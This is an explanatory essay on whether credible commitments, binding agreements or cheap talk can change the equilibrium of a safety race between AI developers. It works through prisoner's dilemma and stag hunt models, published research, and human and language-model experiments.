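# Can credible commitments change the equilibrium of an AI safety race? Cheap talk, binding agreements and mechanism design

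## The safety race as a game

An AI safety race is a competition in which developers of advanced AI can each get ahead by doing less safety work. The developers that train the most capable models are mostly companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Safety work covers testing a model before release, finding out why it misbehaves and building safeguards against misuse. This work takes staff, computing power and time, so a developer that skips some of it can release a model sooner.

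Many people at these companies say they would like everyone to be more careful. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, so it can be used to study whether such statements, or firmer promises, can change what developers do. The firmer promises are called credible commitments. They restrict a developer's own later choices, or change the payoffs of those choices, in ways that others can observe and expect to hold. To tell whether a commitment changes anything, one has to know what the developers would do without it.

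A company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious competitor (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Much of the harm from an AI system also falls on people outside the company, so the company has less reason to pay for preventing it.

People inside the industry describe the same problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the statement and later published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which sorts his proposals by who has to act. Anthropic would unilaterally give outside evaluators employee-like access, but he argued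 that limits on the rate of progress need coordination across the industry and eventually between countries.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, each with a reason to skimp on precautions to finish first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls responsible development a collective action problem, in which companies may all prefer a safer industry and still each have a reason to underinvest in safety. The race can therefore go badly even if no company is reckless or indifferent. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield believed that many AI companies do prefer a safer industry.

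### Two developers, two choices

Two developers, Row and Column, each choose once between Safe and Fast, without seeing the other's choice. Safe means investing fully in safety, and Fast means cutting safety to gain speed. The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

| | Column: Safe | Column: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Safe** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **Row: Fast** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

The payoffs are invented, and each combines everything a developer cares about (profit, prestige, its own survival and the chance of a disaster) into one number. If both developers play Safe, they split the market at low risk and get 6 each. If only one plays Fast, it probably wins the market and gets 8, while the other gets 0, having lost the market and still facing the danger its rival created. If both play Fast, neither gains an advantage and both face the danger, so they get 3 each.

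*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) builds payoffs like these for two countries from four quantities: the value of arriving first (*A*), the value of arriving second (*B*), the chance that a careful player beats one who rushes (*x*), and a loss that both sides bear if either rushes (*c*). Two careful players have even odds, so each expects half of *A* plus half of *B*. A player who rushes alone expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Setting *A* = 11, *B* = 1, *x* = 0.1 and *c* = 2 gives 6 to each player if both are careful, and 8 to a player who rushes alone, with 0 to the other. If both rush, each gets 4 rather than the table's 3, because the model subtracts the same loss whether one player rushes or both do. The table's 3 implies that two careless developers are somewhat more dangerous than one.

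Danger alone may not slow labs down, because each lab collects the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added risk. Gan (2026) calls this the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

The payoffs remain assumptions about the industry. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that supplies several competing firms. In that model, competition pushes the firms to invest in safety, generally more than would maximize the industry's joint profit. If buyers reward safety that strongly, the 8 in the table is wrong, and so are the predictions that follow from it.

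### Best replies, dominance and equilibrium

Suppose Row expects Column to play Safe. Row gets 6 from Safe and 8 from Fast, so Fast is Row's *best reply* to Safe, meaning the choice that gives Row the highest payoff given what Column does. If Row instead expects Column to play Fast, Row gets 0 from Safe and 3 from Fast, so Fast is again the best reply.

Playing Fast instead of Safe raises Row's payoff by 2 if Column plays Safe and by 3 if Column plays Fast. Fast is therefore a *strictly dominant strategy*, a choice that gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. The argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes, so Row doesn't have to trust Column or guess its intentions. Column's payoffs mirror Row's, so both play Fast.

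A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. To find one, go through the cells:

- At Safe/Safe, either developer can switch to Fast and go from 6 to 8, so this is no equilibrium.
- At Safe/Fast and at Fast/Safe, the developer playing Safe can switch and go from 0 to 3, which rules out both cells.
- At Fast/Fast, a developer that switches alone drops from 3 to 0. Neither wants to move, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one.

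Both developers would rather have the 6 each gets from Safe/Safe than the 3 each gets at the Fast/Fast equilibrium, but neither can get there by acting alone. A game is a *prisoner's dilemma* when Fast is strictly dominant but both players prefer Safe/Safe to Fast/Fast. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the label to the AI companies, though whether it fits the real race is open to dispute.

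A choice is *weakly dominant* if it never does worse than the alternative and sometimes does better. Fast becomes weakly dominant if the 8 is lowered to 6, so that a developer gains nothing by being the only one to cut safety. Fast then ties with Safe against a Safe rival and still beats it by 3 against a Fast one. Safe/Safe is now an equilibrium, since a developer that switches alone still gets 6, but it is fragile. If Row sees any chance that Column will choose Fast, then Fast has a higher expected payoff for Row than Safe.

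### Changing the 8 to a 5

Now suppose the payoff from being the only developer to cut safety drops to 5, perhaps because customers leave a developer that cuts corners or because its accident risk reduces the expected prize by more. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | Column: Safe | Column: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Safe** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: Fast** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Against a Safe rival, Safe now yields 6 and Fast yields 5. Against a Fast rival, Fast still yields 3 and Safe yields 0. Each player does best by matching its rival, so neither choice is dominant, and both Safe/Safe and Fast/Fast are equilibria. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare alone.

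What Row should do now depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the probability, in Row's judgment, that Column plays Safe. Safe then pays 6*p* on average, since Row gets 6 if Column is Safe and nothing otherwise. Fast pays 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), which comes to 3 + 2*p*. Safe does at least as well when

6*p* ≥ 3 + 2*p*, that is, when *p* ≥ 0.75.

That threshold is high. A developer that thinks its rival is 70 percent likely to play Safe expects 4.2 from Safe and 4.4 from Fast, so it cuts safety even though it believes its rival probably won't. A developer that puts the odds at fifty-fifty expects 3 from Safe and 4 from Fast. This makes Fast/Fast the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the one players reach if each treats the other's two choices as equally likely. Safe/Safe is better and is stable once both developers expect it, but getting them to expect it is a separate problem.

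Outside observers can find it hard to tell the two games apart. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the country can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause." That reasoning holds whether the table has an 8 or a 5, because Fast is the best reply to Fast in both games. The games differ in what a player would do if it were sure the other side would hold back, which Bessent's remark doesn't address.

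### Three goals for a commitment

"Solving" the race with a pledge or a treaty could mean any of three things, and a commitment that achieves one may not help with another.

The most modest goal is to make Safe/Safe an equilibrium. It isn't one in the original game, because each developer would switch to Fast for the payoff of 8. Anything that lowers that payoff to 5 makes Safe/Safe stable. But Fast/Fast stays stable too, so two developers who distrust each other could accept the change and keep racing.

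A harder goal is to make Safe/Safe the likely outcome when both equilibria exist. One way is to lower the threshold for choosing Safe. If the payoff from cutting safety alone falls from 5 to 2, Safe is the better choice when the rival's probability of playing Safe is at least about 0.43, so a developer with no idea what its rival will do would now play Safe. The other way is to change expectations while keeping the original payoffs. If Row's estimate of the probability that Column plays Safe rises from 0.6 to 0.8, Row switches to Safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same rise in trust would not change Row's choice, because Fast has the higher expected payoff at every probability.

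The most ambitious goal is to make Safe strictly dominant. This requires Fast to have a lower payoff than Safe against a Fast rival too, so a penalty must reduce the 3 in the bottom corner to below 0. Trust then no longer matters, because each developer plays Safe even if it is certain that the other won't.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar three-way split in a richer model. Two profit-maximizing firms each choose a development speed at every moment, while safety knowledge advances independently at a steady rate. Once the leading firm passes the threshold set by that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh compare flat-out racing with what they call pacing, in which the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. Only racing is an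 equilibrium when the risk is low, both patterns are at intermediate risk, and only pacing is when the risk is high. Even at high risk, slowing down isn't dominant in the sense used above, because under pacing a firm that has fallen behind still runs at full speed.

### What the two-by-two table leaves out

Real developers can choose intermediate levels of safety and speed, which a table with only Safe and Fast can't represent. In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes into research on stronger models, while its safety effort stays fixed and the rest of its computing power serves customers. In his illustrative calibration, a lab that halves its research share from 50 to 25 percent reaches the final milestone after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months because the lab's stock of computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

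It also treats the developers as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) instead gives one country a head start, so the leader and the laggard can have different incentives. Each country sets its safety policy anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 is a complete moratorium.

The real race has more than two developers, which makes trust harder. If the stag hunt payoffs stay the same and a single Fast developer is enough to spoil the payoff for every Safe one, Row needs to be 75 percent sure that *all* its rivals will play Safe. If the rivals decide independently, Row needs to be about 87 percent sure of each one when there are two, and about 94 percent sure of each when there are five. Gan finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If every new lab adds its own fixed hazard, individual labs may slow down, but total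 risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

The one-shot table also leaves out time, so it can't show how developers respond to each other's earlier moves or how they act when they are ahead or behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race with both features. In each round, a company moves forward 1 step if it plays Safe, at a cost, or 1.5 steps if it plays Unsafe, which raises its own risk of a setback. The race stops after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader takes the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing an idealized race responded to their opponent's earlier moves, and that those who were behind leaned more toward Unsafe. These were volunteers in a stylized game, and executives may behave differently.

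Repetition can help, since a player who sees the other's past choices can respond to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that cooperation may become possible once players have more than two options, move at different times or meet more than once. Secrecy makes cooperation harder. AI companies often have internal models that the public hasn't seen, and Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay before a firm's new capabilities become visible. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can react, which makes it harder for the two to keep pacing.

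## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

A commitment has to change the payoffs if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but if it is a stag hunt, the commitment only has to convince each developer that the other will be careful. Researchers have built several models to work out which game the developers are in, with conflicting results.

### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

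Many later models build on the one that Armstrong and colleagues published in 2013. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds losing.

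Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop trimming when the gain, *se*/μ, equals the cost, 1/*n*. That gives

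*s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team then expects a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both were fully safe. But if both were fully safe, either would gain by reducing its safety slightly. This is the logic of the prisoner's dilemma, with a continuous range of safety levels instead of two choices. If enmity is halved to 0.5, both teams choose full safety without needing to trust each other.

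In this example, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. When capabilities are public, the leading team cuts its safety if the runner-up is close behind. This is a problem for proposals that rely on developers watching each other's progress.

### When danger changes the game

Abraham and colleagues at RAND found a condition that distinguishes the prisoner's dilemma from the stag hunt. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. The countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less weight on reducing risk, and they agree on the benefits and dangers. Both countries bear the loss *c* from rushing, even if the careful one develops AGI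 first.

Against a careful rival, rushing raises a country's chance of arriving first from one half to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the values of arriving first and second. The price is *c*. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*,

and a stag hunt if *c* is the larger of the two. (Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game".)

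With the numbers from the previous section (*A* = 11, *B* = 1, *x* = 0.1), the gain from rushing is 4. If the loss is 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss rises to 5, a country that rushes alone expects 5 instead of 8, while two careful countries still get 6 each. The same change from 8 to 5 turned the running example into a stag hunt, and here greater danger causes it.

But greater danger doesn't give a country more reason to be careful when its rival is already rushing. With *c* = 5, a careful country facing a rushing one expects a payoff of −3, but would expect 1 if it rushed too. The gap is 4, as it was when *c* was 2, because the country suffers the loss either way. In this model, greater danger can make Safe/Safe stable for countries that trust each other, but no amount of it makes Safe strictly dominant.

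The prisoner's dilemma remains a common starting point. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot version between the United States and China. In the model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### A threshold for pausing

In August 2026 a philosophy teacher objected to this framing in an essay called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. One of the arguments it disputes is by the writer Hunter Ash. Ash wrote that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but that building a superintelligent AI and "firing" it are the same action, so nobody can deter a rival by threatening to retaliate. He concluded that pausing makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe "well north of 50%".

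The essay's game has two sides that each choose to build or to pause, which correspond to Fast and Safe. Winning the race with an AI that stays under control is worth *W*. Losing to such an AI costs the same amount, so it is worth −*W*. A catastrophe is worth *D*, a negative number, to both sides. The letter *p* now stands for the chance that the winner's AI causes a catastrophe, and no longer for trust in a rival. The payoffs follow:

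- If neither side builds, nothing happens and each gets 0.
- A side that builds alone expects (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*.
- A side that pauses while the other builds expects −(1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*.
- If both build, each has even odds of winning. The wins and losses cancel on average, which leaves *pD*.

Pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if 0 is more than (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*. Writing |*D*| for the size of the catastrophe, that means *p*|*D*| > (1 − *p*)*W*, or

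*p* > *W*/(*W* + |*D*|).

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The table shows what one side expects when *W* = 10 and *D* = −90.

| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Build while the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
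| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Pause while the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma at 5 percent, because building alone beats pausing together, and a stag hunt at 20 percent. The author concludes that once both sides are sure of each other, a treaty "doesn't need enforcement, strictly speaking", and the hard part is verification and assurance.

Stag hunts can be very hard to solve. Crossing the 10 percent threshold makes a joint pause stable, but building is still the best reply to a rival that builds. If *t* is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing makes sense only when *t* is at least (1 − *p*)*W*/(*p*|*D*|). With the table's values of *W* and *D*, a side that puts the risk at 12 percent has to be at least 81 percent sure that its rival will pause. At 15 percent risk it has to be 63 percent sure, and at 20 percent risk, 44 percent. A commitment therefore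 has to be most convincing when the risk is just above the 10 percent threshold.

Ash also worried about how terrible it would be to lose. The essay's author replies that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. That is true because nobody loses to a rival that has paused. But the worse losing would be, the more trust a side needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the trust needed at a risk of 20 percent rises from 44 percent to 62 percent.

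### Do the premises hold?

The 10 percent figure assumes that whoever decides to build counts the catastrophe as a loss nine times the size of the prize. A company that bears only part of the harm may count much less. If it counts a third of the loss, its threshold rises to 25 percent, and if it counts a ninth, to 50 percent. Extinction is a partial exception, since the company's leaders and owners would die too.

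The prize could also be bigger than the essay's examples suggest. One reader commented that superintelligence could let an individual decision-maker live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If someone values the prize as highly as they fear the catastrophe, the risk must again reach 50 percent before pausing is their best reply to a pause. If they value the prize twice as highly, the risk must reach 67 percent.

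Losing may also be milder than the essay assumes, especially between companies in the same country. Suppose losing to a controlled AI does the loser no harm. With the table's other numbers, both sides then prefer racing together to pausing together when the risk is below about 5 percent. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. The developers have no shared interest in slowing down, so they have no reason to make commitments to each other, even if the rest of the world would like them to. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only between about 5 and 10 percent, and a stag hunt above that.

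Developers also disagree about *p*. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given figures of 10 percent or more, according to the essay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said only that it is "not zero". Suppose one developer believes 20 percent and its rival believes 5 percent, and both think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. The sceptic will build whatever the other does. The worried developer knows this, so its best response is to build too. They end up at Fast/Fast, even though the worried developer would have paused if its rival had shared its view.

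A developer that puts the risk at 12 percent will build if it sees a one-in-five chance that its rival is a sceptic, even if the rival isn't one. Having more rivals makes it likelier that at least one is a sceptic. Reassurance can't solve this, because a sceptic would build with or without it. A commitment would have to change the sceptic's own payoffs, in this case by removing the 5 it expects from building alone.

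The essay assumes, however, that only the winner's AI matters, since the first superintelligence can stop or defeat any later one. Its author concedes in the comments that if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing might be the only equilibrium at high levels of risk. In the extreme case, each side's AI carries the same independent risk, so joining the race adds danger even if the rival is already building. Once *p* exceeds *W*/|*D*|, or about 11 percent in the example, pausing would be the better response to a rival that builds, and Safe would be strictly dominant without any commitment.

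Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, points out that people can race in earnest even when going fast isn't clearly in their self-interest, so the developers' hurry doesn't settle whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. In his model, two players can each deploy AGI. Whoever goes first pays a cost *I* and, if the AI is safe, takes a prize *V*. In the simplest version, the other player gets none of the prize. If the AI isn't safe, both suffer the catastrophe. In the notation used above, the leader's expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*V* + *pD* − *I*, and the follower's is *pD*.

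The term *pD* is in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better than following whenever (1 − *p*)*V* > *I*, however large the catastrophe. But deploying has a positive expected value only if (1 − *p*)*V* > *I* + *p*|*D*|. Tan calls the range between these two conditions the "suicide region". Players in this range deploy even though they expect a loss, because they expect a larger one if the other player goes first.

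With a prize of 10, a catastrophe of −90, a risk of 20 percent and a deployment cost of 1, the leader expects −11 and the follower −18, so each would rather lead. If the other values stay fixed, players rush to deploy once the prize exceeds 1.25, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 23.75. Doubling the size of the catastrophe raises the second threshold to 46.25 and leaves the first unchanged, which widens the suicide region between them.

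In the essay's table, which uses the same prize, catastrophe and risk, pausing is the best reply to a pause. The two results differ because a player that waits in the essay's stag hunt gets 0 when its rival also pauses, while in Tan's game the rival deploys, so waiting gets −18. Tan draws a similar distinction between his game and that of Abraham and colleagues. He writes that their countries choose before the race begins, whereas his players are already in one and take the rival's acceleration as given.

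The cancellation in Tan's model also happens in RAND's model and the essay's, in the cells where the rival is rushing. Tan has shown why a race that is under way doesn't stop as the danger grows, but not that a joint pause would collapse.

Tan argues that voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs, but this claim goes further than his algebra. If an agreement convinced a player that its rival wouldn't deploy, waiting would be worth 0 instead of −18, and the risk of catastrophe would again affect its decision. Tan allows for a similar effect from monitoring, since reliable evidence that a rival can't deploy for a long time would let the leader put safety first. He also warns that a player who sees its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

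The cancellation depends on both players being equally safe. If a player believes its own AI is 10 percentage points less likely to cause a catastrophe than its rival's, deploying first seems to reduce the risk. If a catastrophe has a payoff of −90, this adds 9 to the expected advantage of deploying. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the developers who most fear a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to race, as long as they believe that someone less careful will deploy if they don't.

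### How people and language models play the race

All of these models assume that players calculate correctly and act on the result. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how real people play in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing one competitor, using the Safe and Unsafe moves described in the previous section.

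If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units, worth £2, or the two split the prize if they were level. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on their group. The risk was proportionally smaller for a winner who had chosen Unsafe less often.

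These rules produce different games in different groups. The table gives a player's expected earnings over an average race of nine rounds if each player makes the same choice every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

In the 10 percent risk group, the game is a deadlock, with Unsafe dominant and both players slightly better off if both choose it than if both choose Safe. In the 60 and 90 percent groups, the payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. But participants could change their choice between rounds, and the extra half step from a single Unsafe round is enough to beat someone who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that one round exposes the winner to a risk of only 10 percent even in the 90 percent group, so a player who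 always chose Safe was easy to exploit.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the others. The researchers found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, a comparison they had planned in advance. Participants' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict their choices either. If people had responded only to the payoffs, the move from 60 to 90 percent should have changed their choices a great deal. In the researchers' model, where successful strategies spread through a population, Unsafe play drops from 98 percent to 2 percent under the main settings.

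The opponent's last move mattered much more. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is weaker. That effect depended on both players' previous moves, and after both had chosen Safe, it was statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses (*p*-values of 0.048 and 0.113). The researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance.

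A stag hunt rewards copying the opponent, but people also copy their opponents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, so we can't use these results to distinguish the two games. The setback also affected only the winner's earnings, so the experiment didn't include the shared catastrophe that the threshold and the suicide region both concern.

A team that included both researchers repeated the race with language models in August 2026. Their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, compares seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. The humans chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close at 54 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (17 percent) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22 percent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 percent) chose it less often. Three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

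The models also differed in how they responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Over the same range, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe play fell from 100 percent to 54 percent, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12 and 15 percent.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. When the prompt described a company's executive as willing to take risks instead of cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model they tried. Choices this sensitive to wording are weak evidence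 of how real developers would respond to the payoffs.

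## Cheap talk and why it leaves the equilibrium unchanged

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the heads of four leading AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on September 12, 2026. Amodei published his essay on pacing in the morning, and by the evening Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had agreed with it. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour established companies.

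Sacks suspected that the statements were cheap talk. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) defines this as messages that are costless (they don't directly affect anyone's payoff), nonbinding (the speaker can still do something else) and nonverifiable (no court or auditor can establish whether they were true). Altman's "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" has all three properties. Two other announcements from that day fit the definition less well. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic lets evaluators in, and OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026 may cost it money.

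### The argument step by step

Cheap talk adds a stage to the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where a developer gets 8 for being the only one to cut safety. Row and Column first send each other any message they like, then choose between Safe and Fast at the same time. A strategy now consists of a message and a plan for what to play after each possible exchange of messages.

1. Messages don't enter the payoffs. Whatever the developers say, the numbers in the table are still 6, 0, 8 and 3.
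2. Messages don't restrict choices. A developer that has promised Safe can still play Fast.
3. After every exchange, then, the developers face the original table, in which Fast is strictly dominant.
4. A developer that plays Safe after any exchange that really takes place could do better by switching to Fast. So every equilibrium of the game with talk ends in Fast/Fast.

This argument doesn't depend on the content of the messages. The developers can make solemn promises, issue a joint statement or talk for a year, and step 3 still holds when they choose how to act.

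It also doesn't matter how much they trust each other. Suppose Row promises to play Safe, and Column thinks Row will keep the promise with probability *p*. Column then expects 6*p* from Safe and 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from Fast. The difference is

(3 + 5*p*) − 6*p* = 3 − *p*.

Fast is better for Column by 3 if it thinks Row is lying, and by 2 if it is certain that Row is telling the truth. Trust reduces the advantage of Fast by a third but can't remove it, because a developer that knows its rival will be careful can get the payoff of 8 by choosing Fast.

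Farrell and Rabin make the same point with an example in which two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, each choose high or low effort in a joint project. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Susan can promise high effort, but even if Roberto believes her, he does better by slacking.

Farrell and Rabin add that real prisoners might talk in ways that change the game. Susan could threaten to kill Roberto if he informs on her, and he might believe her. Such a threat works by changing the payoff Roberto expects from informing, so by definition it isn't cheap talk.

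### What a rival learns from "we value safety"

A developer that says "we value safety" is describing what kind of company it is, which game theorists call its *type*, without promising to do anything in particular. Rivals might still find this useful, because in a stag hunt a developer's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

Farrell and Rabin show when such descriptions carry information, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco thinks the two are equally likely. Rayco wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Suppose first that Sally wants this too, because she would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it. She then has no reason to lie, so she tells Rayco her ability and Rayco believes her.

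Now suppose the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, so Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She would then say she is able even if she weren't, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim. It gives her the undemanding job, which is the better choice when she is equally likely to be able or not.

A safety race resembles the case in which Sally always wants the better-paid job. Suppose Column has the stag hunt payoffs, with 5 for cutting safety alone. It will then play Safe only if it is at least 75 percent sure that Row will. Row may be a careful developer with the same payoffs, or a ruthless one that would get 8 for cutting safety alone and always plays Fast. Column initially thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Row is careful.

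If Column trusts Row, a careful Row gets 6 instead of 3 and a ruthless Row gets 8 instead of 3. Since both types gain if Column thinks Row is careful, both say "we value safety", and Column still puts the odds at 60 percent. Column therefore plays Fast, and a careful Row that foresees this plays Fast too.

The statement would carry information if some ruthless developers were too honest or too proud to make it. Out of 100 possible Rows, 60 are careful and 40 are ruthless. If only half of the ruthless ones made the statement, 60 of the 80 speakers would be careful, which is the 75 percent that Column needs. But a ruthless developer that stayed silent would get 3 instead of 8, so it would have a strong reason to make the statement too.

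Companies' statements about safety also reach audiences other than their rivals. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it hasn't chosen. Careful and ruthless companies therefore both have another reason to say that they put safety first.

Every cheap talk game also has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the listener ignores all messages and the speaker, knowing this, may as well say anything. This equilibrium exists even when the speaker has no reason to lie, but Farrell and Rabin think it is absurd in that case, because people who share a language don't treat plain statements as noise. Listeners start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a rival understands the claim "we value safety" but has little reason to believe it, because anyone would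 have a motive to make it.

### When interests partly overlap

Between full honesty and babbling there is a middle ground, which Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, mapped out. In their model, a sender knows a number that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The sender would like the action to be somewhat different from the one that the receiver would choose with full information. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender then divides the possible numbers into ranges and reports only which range the true number falls in. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more ranges there can be. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found mistakes in the proof of one theorem but confirmed the theorem itself.)

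Suppose a developer has measured how dangerous a new training method is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rival considers every value equally likely and will match its caution to the danger it expects. The developer wants the rival to be 0.05 more cautious than the danger warrants. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the rival's caution and the level that side wants.

The developer can't credibly report an exact level of danger, because it would always add 0.05 and the rival would learn to subtract it. But it can credibly say "low" (below about 0.13), "medium" (0.13 to 0.47) or "high" (above 0.47). The rival responds with caution of about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73, the middle of each range. If the true danger is 0.40, the developer wants the rival to choose 0.45. It truthfully says "medium", because the resulting 0.30 is closer to 0.45 than the 0.73 it would get by saying "high",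 the only exaggeration available.

If the developer wants 0.10 of extra caution instead of 0.05, it can credibly distinguish only two ranges. At 0.25 or more, it cannot credibly convey any information.

How much cheap talk can convey therefore depends on its subject. A developer that describes its own values wants the rival to play Safe whatever the truth is, so its words carry no information. When developers discuss a danger that threatens them both, their interests overlap more, and a rival might learn something even from rough, self-interested warnings. This could help with the disagreements about the risk of catastrophe described in the previous section, but only if the information is strong enough to change the sceptic's mind.

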